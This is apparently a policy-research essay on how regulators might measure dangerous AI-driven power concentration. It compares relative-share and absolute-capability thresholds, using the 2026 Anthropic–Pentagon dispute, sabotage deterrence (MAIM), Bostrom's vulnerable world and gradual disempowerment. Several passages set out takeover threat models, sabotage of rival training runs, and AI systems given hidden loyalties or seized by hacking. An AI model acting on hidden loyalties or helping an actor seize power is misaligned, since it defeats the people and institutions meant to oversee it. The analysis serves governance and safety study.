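While Anthropic was ahead in cyber capability, it was losing a dispute with the US government. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, already used Anthropic's Claude models widely. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, where officials used Claude for intelligence analysis, among other things.

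Anthropic's contract and the safeguards in its models ruled out two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon wanted those limits removed so that it could use the models "for any lawful purpose". DW reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but thought that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases.

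The talks failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had Anthropic declared a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its own work and its contractors' work. He used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the government on one. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

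In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the statutes differ. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person" and requires no hostile intent. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposes a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), but Morse thinks the court will probably grant one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

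The government showed its power more directly in June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

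A threshold based on lead over other developers would have classed Anthropic as dangerous in the spring of 2026, as would an absolute threshold based on the ability to find flaws in browsers. An absolute threshold that measured the company's power against the American government's would correctly have classed it as not dangerous, since officials switched off its best models for more than two weeks by sending a letter.

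The episode is good evidence about a company that accepts the law, but weaker evidence about one whose leaders have decided to break it. To enforce its order against such a company, the government would have to send police to data centres or tell cloud companies to cut the company off. In 2026 it could almost certainly have done that, but a company that ran the police's own computers would be harder to stop.

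The dispute also shows that counting developers is a poor way to judge the danger from a government. A government that owns no frontier model has a share of zero, but if it can make developers accept any use it declares lawful, it can have the capabilities of all of them, including for tasks that a human soldier or analyst might refuse. The department would answer that elected leaders should control the armed forces and that a supplier with a veto over military uses has power nobody voted for. That is a serious argument about who should have the power, but on either view, counting only what each side owns is a mistake.

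In its ruling on Anthropic, the appeals court came close to saying that a supplier's influence over a customer doesn't depend on its market share. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. The judges found it sufficient for upholding the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They treated training as a source of influence over the customer, and a company with a tenth of the market has that influence as much as a monopolist does.

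The government also still depended on its supplier to some extent. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials point to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos as a sign of what the government could lose by excluding its maker.

### Shares that only look dispersed

A relative measure can also go wrong by treating companies controlled by the same people as rivals. Suppose five developers each have 20% of a country's AI capability. Counted separately, they give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of 2,000, and none is ahead of the others. If one investor controls two of them, the index should be 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. If one person can direct all five, it should be 10,000.

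Adding shares together like this makes sense for an owner who can give orders. A supplier usually can't give orders, but it can refuse to supply. Suppose the leader has 40% and three rivals have 20% each, so together they outmatch it 60 to 40. Two of the rivals rent their computers from the leader's parent company. If the parent cuts them off during a crisis, the leader faces a single opponent with half its capability. Its share of what is still running has risen to 67%, although it has added no chips.

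Suppliers differ in how fast they could do this. An operator of data centres could stop a customer's models within minutes. If a chipmaker refused new orders, its customers would still have the chips they had already bought and would fall behind over months or years. The very high shares that Stead and Hobbs give for Nvidia and TSMC therefore matter more for who can grow than for who would win a sudden confrontation. An interruption at TSMC would slow nearly every developer at once and might barely change their relative shares.

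Some of these ties already exist between competitors. Google develops its own Gemini models, is a partner in Glasswing, and sells Glasswing's participants access to Mythos Preview through its cloud service. Amazon and Microsoft sell the same access. These ties don't show that the companies act together, and a developer that can sell through three clouds depends less on each one. But a regulator would need to examine the contracts before assuming that Google and Anthropic are free to resist each other.

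A government overseer shared by the developers is the hardest case, because it may be able both to stop a developer and to direct how its models are used. The June order stopped one company's models. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. A president who wanted to seize power might use the standard to shut down the models of companies that refused to help, while leaving a cooperative company's models running.

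Resistance in that situation might have to come from inside the companies and from the courts. In February, more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist asking for limits like Anthropic's on military use of Gemini. Their letter doesn't change Google's relative share, but staff who would refuse an unlawful order make it harder for one overseer to command several companies at once.

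## When everyone holds powerful AI

Many actors might hold powerful AI with no common owner, supplier or overseer. Each would have a small share, but any of them might be able to do great harm. None would exceed a limit on relative share, but a regulator enforcing a limit on absolute capability might have to investigate all of them.

### What "everyone" can mean

"Everyone" could mean the handful of major powers, all 193 members of the United Nations, every firm that wants powerful AI, or every person on Earth. With equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index would be 2,000 for five powers, 52 for 193 states and 1 for 10,000 firms. A competition authority would see little difference between 193 holders and 10,000, but a health ministry worried about engineered diseases would care most about that step, because it is when small private groups get the technology.

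Giving everyone access to the same model also leaves them far from equal in power, because publishing its parameters doesn't change who owns the chips needed to run it. If each running copy needs eight chips, a hobbyist with eight chips can run one copy, while a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500.

How much this inequality matters depends on the task. One copy may be enough to find a flaw in a government's software or to help a biologist make a virus. Replacing a country's police and tax inspectors would take many thousands of copies running every day. Giving everyone access to a model could therefore enable many more people to cause serious harm, while leaving the power to govern with whoever owns the data centres.

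People who use a model through a company's online service don't control their access to it. The company can cut them off, and so can a government with power over the company, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but their capabilities trail those of the best closed models by months.

### The case for wide possession

Forethought's argument that holders of equally powerful AI could keep each other in check depends on someone noticing an attempt to seize power in time, being able to stop it, and being willing to take the risk. Equally powerful AI helps with the first two conditions but does little to make anyone willing to take the risk.

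People may also behave better among equals. Someone who needs customers, colleagues and allies has to listen when they object, and usually adjusts before the quarrel does serious damage. If he no longer needs them, that pressure disappears, and his aims may get worse even if they were good at first. This is plausible for companies and governments that deal with each other repeatedly and in public, but it hardly applies to a person who acts once, in secret, and doesn't expect to live among his equals afterwards.

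More holders don't necessarily mean more willing defenders, because each may leave the job to somebody else. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that one intervention is enough to stop a coup, that stopping it is worth B to every bystander, and that intervening costs c. If each of n bystanders intervenes with the probability that makes acting and waiting equally attractive, then

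chance that nobody intervenes = (c/B)^(n/(n−1))

If a bystander who intervenes loses a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody intervenes is 1% with two bystanders, 8% with ten and almost 10% with thousands. If the bystander loses half the benefit, the chances are 25%, 46% and almost 50%. The model leaves out alliances and police forces, which are meant to settle in advance who will act. Without them, adding holders of powerful AI makes it slightly less likely that anyone will intervene.

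But collusion is easier when only a few actors hold powerful AI. Three companies could agree to divide control of a government among themselves much more easily than three hundred could.

### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

The best-known defence of letting a dangerous weapon spread comes from the study of international politics. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) challenged the common view that every new nuclear state makes the world more dangerous. He found it odd that people expected future nuclear states to do to one another what the existing ones had never done.

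He argued that states start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose. Britain and France drifted carelessly into the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 because they expected an easy victory, but Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious in the Cuban missile crisis. A nuclear state can punish an attacker even if it can't stop the attack, and the closer the attacker comes to winning, the more likely that punishment becomes. A state that can deter attacks this way also needs less territory to be secure, which removes a major cause of war.

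Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons would make war more likely if they made attacks more effective and blackmail more compelling, and less likely if they made defence and deterrence easier. He also recognised that two states have a strong reason to strike first if each can destroy the other's forces in one surprise attack.

AI is less suited to deterrence than nuclear weapons are. An attacker may be able to use it to seize things intact, and the victim may not know whom to punish. A nuclear arsenal also remains useful after a rival builds a better one, because missiles don't have to defeat other missiles. AI systems that attack and defend networks do have to counter each other, so one new model could make existing defences obsolete.

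Waltz's case also depended on nuclear weapons spreading slowly. By his count, seven states had joined the nuclear club in its first 35 years, and he called this slow pace fortunate. By contrast, AI developers catch up with each other in months.

He thought that two great powers kept the peace better than several, because with several it is often unclear who threatens whom and who should respond. He expected nuclear weapons to spread without creating more great powers, since new nuclear states would lack the resources to rival the United States and the Soviet Union. His argument therefore gives some support to wide possession under two dominant powers, but hardly any to a world of 193 equally strong states, let alone 10,000 equally strong firms.

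The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed even about nuclear weapons. He and Waltz debated the question in a later book, also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, in which Sagan argued that "more will be worse". He worried less about governments' intentions than about accidents, miscalculations and the biases of the organisations that handle the weapons. A state that wants to avoid war can still have a general who favours a preventive strike or a crew that misreads a radar screen.

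In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom notes that even an experienced nuclear state could badly misjudge its own weapons. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, American scientists calculated that the bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, and its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is a reasonable point about a disaster nobody recovers from. But a world with only one nuclear power would also depend on that power's restraint every time.

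### One willing user

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government might have banned nuclear physics, but students would have guessed the reason and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In his optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed, governments ban glass, and the police raid homes and execute people for possessing the materials.

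This thought experiment illustrates his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

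The danger comes from what Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. A large enough population will include somebody willing to do almost anything, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. Having AI holders check one another does little against such a person, because he doesn't need to keep power after the attack.

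How easy the technology has to be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead make a germ that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so willing groups do exist.

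This danger is smaller when only a few actors hold the technology. If only one in a million potential users would launch a nuclear attack for its own sake, a dozen nuclear states need not worry much about it. They have more to fear from a situation that gives ordinary leaders a reason to attack. In Bostrom's example, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whoever strikes first survives. Even cautious governments could then go to war simply because they feared each other.

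### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the holders' actions are independent. The chance that one holder doesn't cause it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n holders does is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the yearly risk is about 1% with ten holders, 63% with a thousand and almost 100% with ten thousand. The risk also accumulates over time: the risk from ten holders over a century is the same 63% as from a thousand holders in one year, so having few holders only delays the danger.

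Nobody knows p for AI, and even for nuclear weapons the record only rules out high values. Nine states have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used one in war since 1945. If each state had a 1% chance of using one in any given year, the chance of such a record would be below 1%. At 0.1% a year it would be 61%, and at 0.01% it would be 95%. The record is therefore good evidence against 1% but barely helps to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

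Holders also differ in how much risk they pose. If nine of ten holders each pose a yearly risk of 0.01% and the tenth poses a risk of 1%, the total is about 1.1%. Taking the technology away from the tenth would cut the total to about 0.09%, so who holds it can matter more than how many do.

The independence assumption matters a great deal when there are many holders. Suppose a crisis occurs in one year in a hundred, each holder has a 10% chance of attacking in that year, and nobody attacks in other years. Each holder's average is still 0.1% a year. But with a thousand holders, the yearly chance of at least one attack falls from 63% to 1%, because attacks happen only in crises. The expected number of attacks stays the same, so a crisis year has about a hundred of them. Imitation could produce similar clusters, and Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea.

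Defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. If it stops 99 attempts in 100, the effective p falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. A thousand holders then create a yearly risk of 1% rather than 63%, and ten thousand create 9.5%. To keep the total risk roughly constant, the share of attempts that get past defences has to fall to a tenth each time the number of holders grows tenfold. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, defences may or may not improve that fast as everyone invests more.

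Deterrence works by changing intentions, so it can remove only the risk from people who fear punishment. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and nine-tenths of that risk comes from such people. Perfect deterrence would cut the yearly risk from a thousand holders to 9.5%, but the risk from ten thousand would still be 63%.

The formula assumes that one success is enough. This is right for a pandemic but often wrong for a seizure of power, because the other holders can fight back. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance of attempting a takeover in a given year, and all the others unite against anyone who tries. Under the ratio form of the contest success function, with the decisiveness parameter m set to 1, a holder who tries to take over has a 1/n chance of winning if there are n equal holders. The table compares this with a case in which every attempt succeeds.

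| Holders | Yearly risk if every attempt succeeds | Yearly risk if all the others unite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% |

If m is 2, the risk in the last column falls as holders are added, from about 0.01% with ten to about 0.0001% with a thousand. Wide possession of powerful AI can therefore lower the risk that one holder takes over the world while raising the risk that one holder destroys it. But if the target is one weak government and the other holders stand aside, the risk of a takeover also follows the first risk column.

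Bostrom's remedies could also concentrate power. He writes that a general defence against cheap means of mass destruction would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. For biology, he suggests the milder step of having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting everyone own a synthesis machine. Under either remedy, many people give up a dangerous ability to a few. A government that could watch everyone to stop pandemics could use the same system to find its opponents.

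### Deterrence by sabotage

A few major powers might avoid both extremes by restraining one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They assume that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and use it to dominate everyone else. A state that saw such an attempt would sabotage it, and since every state would expect this, none would try.

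Sabotage could begin with hidden interference in a rival's training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and end with missile strikes on data centres. States have sabotaged nuclear programmes in similar ways. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, American cyber sabotage of North Korea, and Allied operations against Nazi Germany. It adds that mutual threats of sabotage can be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

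Unlike nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation, MAIM depends on sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, infer that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. Their main example of a target for sabotage is a large fleet of AI systems that does AI research with no human involvement. This threshold is absolute because it depends on what the systems do, regardless of how far ahead their owner is. The reason for the threshold is largely relative, since the fear is that one state would leap ahead of the others, although a state might also lose control of what it built.

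Critics doubt that states could enforce such a threshold. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and the defender must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The defender also needs credible means and credible will to carry out its threat. The threatened penalty must outweigh the rival's gain, and the rival must take penalties into account when it decides what to do.

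MIRI thinks MAIM fails several of these conditions, above all the one on monitoring. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. Once research is fully automated, rivals may have little time to react. Threatening sabotage to force inspections doesn't solve this, because rivals would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

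MIRI also argues that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A developer can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. In the simulation exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing, though more slowly. The sample was small, and players in a game risk less than governments do.

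Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state threatened with an attack on its AI programme loses the programme if it stops voluntarily and loses much the same thing if it carries on and is attacked, so it may decide to risk the attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts the premise that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart.

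Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become huge once AI does the research. They add that most projections have this process taking months or years, which leaves rivals time to act. A state that carried on regardless would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and no rival has tested them. They say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can verify agreements properly.

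Their reply works better for delay than for lasting prevention. A vague threat may deter an attack on a power grid because everyone can tell when the grid has gone down, but a foreign government can't easily tell whether AI is doing 80% or 100% of a laboratory's research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the arrangement could become more dangerous over time. If AI makes laboratories much better at detecting intruders, hidden sabotage stops working, and missiles may be the only threat left.

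MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of AI. Other analysts prefer to make a rival's success less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience would raise the level of capability a rival needs to win, and it doesn't require anyone to judge how close the rival has come.

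MAIM is a plan for a few states. Ten states form 45 pairs that would have to watch each other, while 193 states form 18,528. A government also cannot deter a terrorist who has no data centre to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine deterrence between states with efforts to keep AI systems that can act as hackers or virologists away from rogue actors. Their balance among great powers thus depends on most people not having the most dangerous systems.

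This kind of balance also does little to protect people from their own government. A president could use AI well below the forbidden level to replace officials who refuse illegal orders, and foreign rivals would have no reason to bomb his data centres over it.

### Losing power with nobody in charge

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people could lose power even if no holder of powerful AI attacks anyone or pulls ahead of the others. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well, the paper argues, partly because these institutions couldn't function without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

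Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps human managers after its competitors have switched to better and cheaper AI loses business. A government that limits AI in its ministries or army may fall behind other states. Each decision can be sensible, even popular, and still leave people with less influence once everyone has made it. Losing influence in one area then makes further losses harder to resist in others, because the owners of automated firms can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that needs fewer workers can more easily ignore a strike.

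People could get richer while losing political influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 55 and owners of capital 45. AI then raises output to 600 but reduces the workers' share to 10%. Workers now get 60 units, slightly more than before, while owners get 540, twelve times what they had before. The workers can buy more goods, but if both groups try to buy political influence, the workers, who once had a small advantage, are now outspent nine to one. If the owners were ten thousand firms of equal size, the concentration index would be close to zero throughout.

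People have long found new jobs after machines destroyed old ones, which is some reason to expect them to do so again. But most earlier machines replaced particular skills and left people with others to sell, whereas AI developers are trying to build systems that can do nearly every job. If the developers fail, or if people still prefer human nurses, teachers and priests, workers will keep some of their bargaining power.

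Voting is a better answer. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in democracies, although most no longer work. A majority without jobs could vote to tax the owners of AI or to take a share of the companies. But pensioners' votes take effect through officials, judges and police officers, who are mostly human and could refuse to help a government that ignored an election. After automation has replaced those people, a majority would depend on whoever controls their replacements to carry out its vote.

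Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some evidence about governments that don't need their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built before a government stops needing its citizens' work may therefore survive the change. However, Norway's government still employs Norwegians, so its history is weak evidence about a state that has automated its own staff.

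It might also help if everyone had a capable and loyal AI system. Such a system could explain a bill, find other people with the same interests and bargain on their behalf, which would make it easier for a scattered public to organise. Much would depend on compute, because giving a company and a citizen the same model won't make them equal if the company can use a thousand times as much compute for lobbying as the citizen can for his defence.

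Gradual disempowerment is the only danger in this section that a regulator would miss by applying both measures only to individual holders of AI. In this scenario, no firm has a large share, and perhaps none could defeat a state. To detect it, the regulator would have to track the share of income that goes to labour, or the share of essential public jobs that people still do.

### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

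In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked experts whether frontier AI, the most advanced AI of its time, would be concentrated or widely spread in 2035. It emailed its members and those of a network of similar institutes, and received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June.

In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents set a slider between 0 and 100. One end meant that two or three actors could build frontier systems, and the other that dozens could do so independently. On a second slider, respondents rated whether international rules for AI would be coherent or fragmented. They also answered questions about what events might change their answers.

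Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that 46% of respondents expected concentration and 54% expected diffusion. The answers clustered near the two ends of the scale, and only 10% fell between 40 and 60. A compromise forecast, such as a dozen developers, would therefore misrepresent what most respondents believed.

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (Brandt and Segal) suggests that the explanation is a disagreement about cost. If better AI keeps requiring more data and computing power, few actors will be able to afford it, but new methods or chips could make it cheap enough for many. More than 65% of respondents said a major open-source frontier release, or a coalition of poorer countries with shared computers, would spread the capability. More than 60% said the nationalisation of a leading laboratory or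 a serious accident would concentrate it.

Respondents agreed much more about governments. Over 80% expected international rules to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace with AI. About three-quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states.

The sample is not representative of experts worldwide. Of those who gave their location, 84% were based in North America, and only 39% of those who rated their technical knowledge of AI called themselves familiar or deeply familiar with the subject. Younger respondents were more likely to forecast concentration, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 doing so, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was the largest, but weighting the three groups equally would raise the overall share forecasting concentration only to about 49%, so the experts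 would still be split.

The question was about who would build the best systems of 2035, and respondents were told to treat the frontier as a moving target, so their forecasts were about relative position. Two or three developers could be alone at the frontier in 2035 while millions of people ran models better than anything available in 2026. An expert who forecasts concentration can therefore still expect everyone to hold AI that is powerful by today's standards.

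Even the diffuse end of the scale is far from a world where everyone holds powerful AI. With p at 0.1% a year, the yearly risk is 0.3% with three holders and about 5% with fifty. The survey included no question about a world with thousands of holders, where the risk of at least one willing user would be far greater.

### How the two measures judge each version

The table assumes equal shares, a 40% limit on relative share, and AI capable enough to do serious harm.

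| Who holds powerful AI | Each holder's share | Relative alarm | Absolute alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five major powers | 20% | off | on for small states, and for each power's own institutions |
| All 193 states | 0.5% | off | on wherever AI can replace the officials who might refuse |
| 10,000 firms | 0.01% | off | on if one firm could overpower a weak government |
| All individuals | almost zero | off | on if one copy is enough for mass destruction |

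The relative measure signals no danger in any row. It is most reliable in the first, where five powers have equal AI, good defences and a clear view of one another. Those conditions may well prevent any of them from conquering the rest. If conquest were the only concern, it would be correct for a share limit not to restrict them. But the limit would also fail to account for what each power could do to a small neighbour or to its own courts.

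When every state or every firm holds powerful AI, each holder's relative share is low. A low share means that no holder could defeat the others combined and dominate the world, but it doesn't rule out a successful attack on one weak state. If individuals can use AI to cause mass destruction, a limit on relative share won't prevent it, because a person with almost none of the world's AI can still do it.

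If everyone has the same model but some have more compute, an actor may still cross a danger threshold based on relative share. A company that runs half the world's copies of the model has half the total AI power, no matter who else has downloaded it. Relative share would then identify the actor best placed to run a country with AI, but not the one most likely to release a virus.

The absolute alarm detects most of these dangers, but it can't distinguish between holders once all of them set it off. A list of ten thousand firms doesn't help an inspectorate that can visit fifty a year decide where to go, and it can't visit every citizen. A duty on every holder may still make sense if it is easy to meet, such as reporting a theft. Beyond that, the government would gain more by repairing its software, stockpiling vaccines and keeping human officials in posts where a refusal matters.

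## Thresholds that use both measures

If ten thousand firms exceeded an absolute threshold, inspectors could use relative share to choose which fifty to visit first. Regulators and companies already have rules that combine a relative test with an absolute one, though they wrote them for dangers other than a seizure of power. How a rule combines the two tests matters as much as where it sets the limits, because each combination leads to different mistakes.

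### Both limits, either limit or a ratio

A regulator could set one limit on share and another on capability, then treat an actor as dangerous if it exceeds either limit, or only if it exceeds both. It could also divide the actor's capability by the strength of those who could resist, and act when the result gets too high.

To compare the first two options, suppose that 100 actors hold advanced AI and five are dangerous. Assume also that each measure alone misses a fifth of the dangerous actors and wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

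| Rule | Dangerous actors caught, out of 5 | Harmless actors flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 4 | 9.5 |
| Both limits | 3.2 | 1 |
| Either limit | 4.8 | 18 |

Requiring an actor to exceed both limits almost eliminates false alarms but misses over a third of the dangerous actors, since an actor that appears to fall below either limit is not flagged. The difference between the rules shrinks if the two measures share a source of error. For example, a developer that hides a data centre could lower both its apparent share and its apparent capability.

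A regulator that acted only when a developer exceeded both limits would have left OpenAI alone in 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals but could do little against a state. It would also ignore a small developer able to overpower a weak state, which is a much worse mistake. A rule that applies when a developer exceeds either limit would catch the small developer, but it would also have flagged OpenAI, and it would flag everyone if everyone had powerful AI. It is therefore best suited to light duties, such as reporting.

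The ratio comes closest to what a regulator wants to know. Write A for the actor's capability, D for the state's own defences, B₁, B₂ and so on for the strength of others who might help, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the chance that each of them acts in time. Then

ratio = A / (D + w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …)

A regulator should calculate the ratio of a company's capability to the defenders' separately for each group of defenders that might turn up. Suppose a company has 200 units, the state's defences are worth 100, and an ally with 900 units has a 20% chance of arriving in time. The ratio is 0.2 if the ally comes and 2 if it doesn't, so the company has an 80% chance of facing a state it can beat. A single ratio based on the defenders' expected strength of 280 units would be about 0.7, which would wrongly suggest that the state would hold.

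The ratio rises when the resistance weakens, which is an advantage over a share limit or a fixed capability limit. If a president controls 60 units of AI capability and the officials and soldiers who might stop him are worth 100, the ratio is 0.6. If he dismisses half of them, it doubles to 1.2, though he has no more AI than before. His share of AI and its absolute capability would not change.

The drawback is that somebody has to estimate who would resist. Officials' loyalty is hard to measure, and if a government published its estimates, plotters would learn which officials to replace first.

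### Stead and Hobbs's definition

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration in three parts. AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower most people, they do so, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched in "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

The first part uses both measures. "Enough" power is an absolute level, but two of the three routes to it are relative, namely unequal access to AI models and unequal access to chips and data centres. On the third route, an actor gains more than others from widely available AI because it already has something else. For example, a government might combine ordinary AI with its police force, or a developer might sell its AI to everyone and keep almost all of the profit. Such an actor could have a small share of the world's AI.

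The full definition is met too late to serve as a warning. Once an actor has disempowered most people and nobody can reverse it, no regulator is left to respond. This is not a flaw in Stead and Hobbs's work, because they offer their framework for comparing scenarios and finding places to intervene. But anyone who wanted a threshold would have to replace the second and third parts of the definition with signs that appear earlier.

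Three of their own mechanisms of entrenchment would provide such signs: leaders stop depending on a coalition of generals, officials or board members who could remove them, the state and the economy stop needing people's work, and society can no longer function without certain AI systems. All three can develop for years before anyone seizes power. A government could watch for them by regularly recounting the people whose cooperation an illegal order would need and testing how long its tax office could operate without its AI supplier. To replace the second part, a regulator could ask whether the actor would be able to disempower a majority if it tried.

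The amount of warning also depends on how an actor gets ahead. Stead and Hobbs distinguish a lead that grows gradually, one that appears rapidly because AI starts improving itself, and one that somebody obtains instantly by hacking AI systems, giving them specific loyalties or seizing them by force. An annual survey might catch the first but probably not the second. In the third case, the actor's own share and capability may be close to zero until they take control of the systems, so a regulator would have to assess how much power those systems would give to whoever captured them.

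The word "majority" sets a high bar too, because Stead and Hobbs are concerned with severe disempowerment worldwide. A dictator who seized a country of ten million people would disempower about 0.1% of humanity, so a threshold for coups would have to refer to a majority of one country's people.

### Limiting what one person can direct

Forethought recommends capping the military AI that any one person directs, so that nobody has enough to stage a coup. Like the ratio, this cap compares what one person controls with the forces that would intervene.

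Suppose an army has 1,000 AI-controlled robots, and the defence ministry estimates that 150 could take the capital before anyone stopped them. It therefore lets each commander direct at most 100. Two commanders conspiring would control 200, so the cap protects only against a commander acting alone unless the ministry lowers it.

A cap is harder to apply to the head of state. In many countries, the president can lawfully command the entire army, so a literal cap would conflict with the office. The cap could still work if "direct" meant directing robots without the consent of anyone who can refuse. The law might let the president deploy up to 100 robots inside the country on his own authority but require the legislature's approval for more. This would delay the response to a real emergency, and a president planning a coup would probably claim that there was one.

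Someone else could gain control of the robots through the company that built them. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several providers, which limits what a hidden loyalty in one company's products can achieve. The number of providers an army needs depends on the absolute number of robots needed for a coup, which here is 150. With four equal providers, each would have built 250 of the 1,000 robots. The ministry would need at least seven to keep each provider's total below 150.

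### Power that nobody can check

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Stead and Hobbs, by contrast, write that an actor has to exercise AI-derived power for it to cause harm. On Pettit's view, a company able to override a country's courts already wrongs that country's citizens, so a capability threshold would mark a present wrong as well as a future danger.

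For Pettit, the capacity to interfere with people is domination only if the interference is arbitrary, which roughly means that the people affected have no control over it. A tax authority can take a third of somebody's income, but it doesn't dominate him if courts and voters can hold it to the law. If Pettit is right, a regulator needs to measure accountability as well as share and capability.

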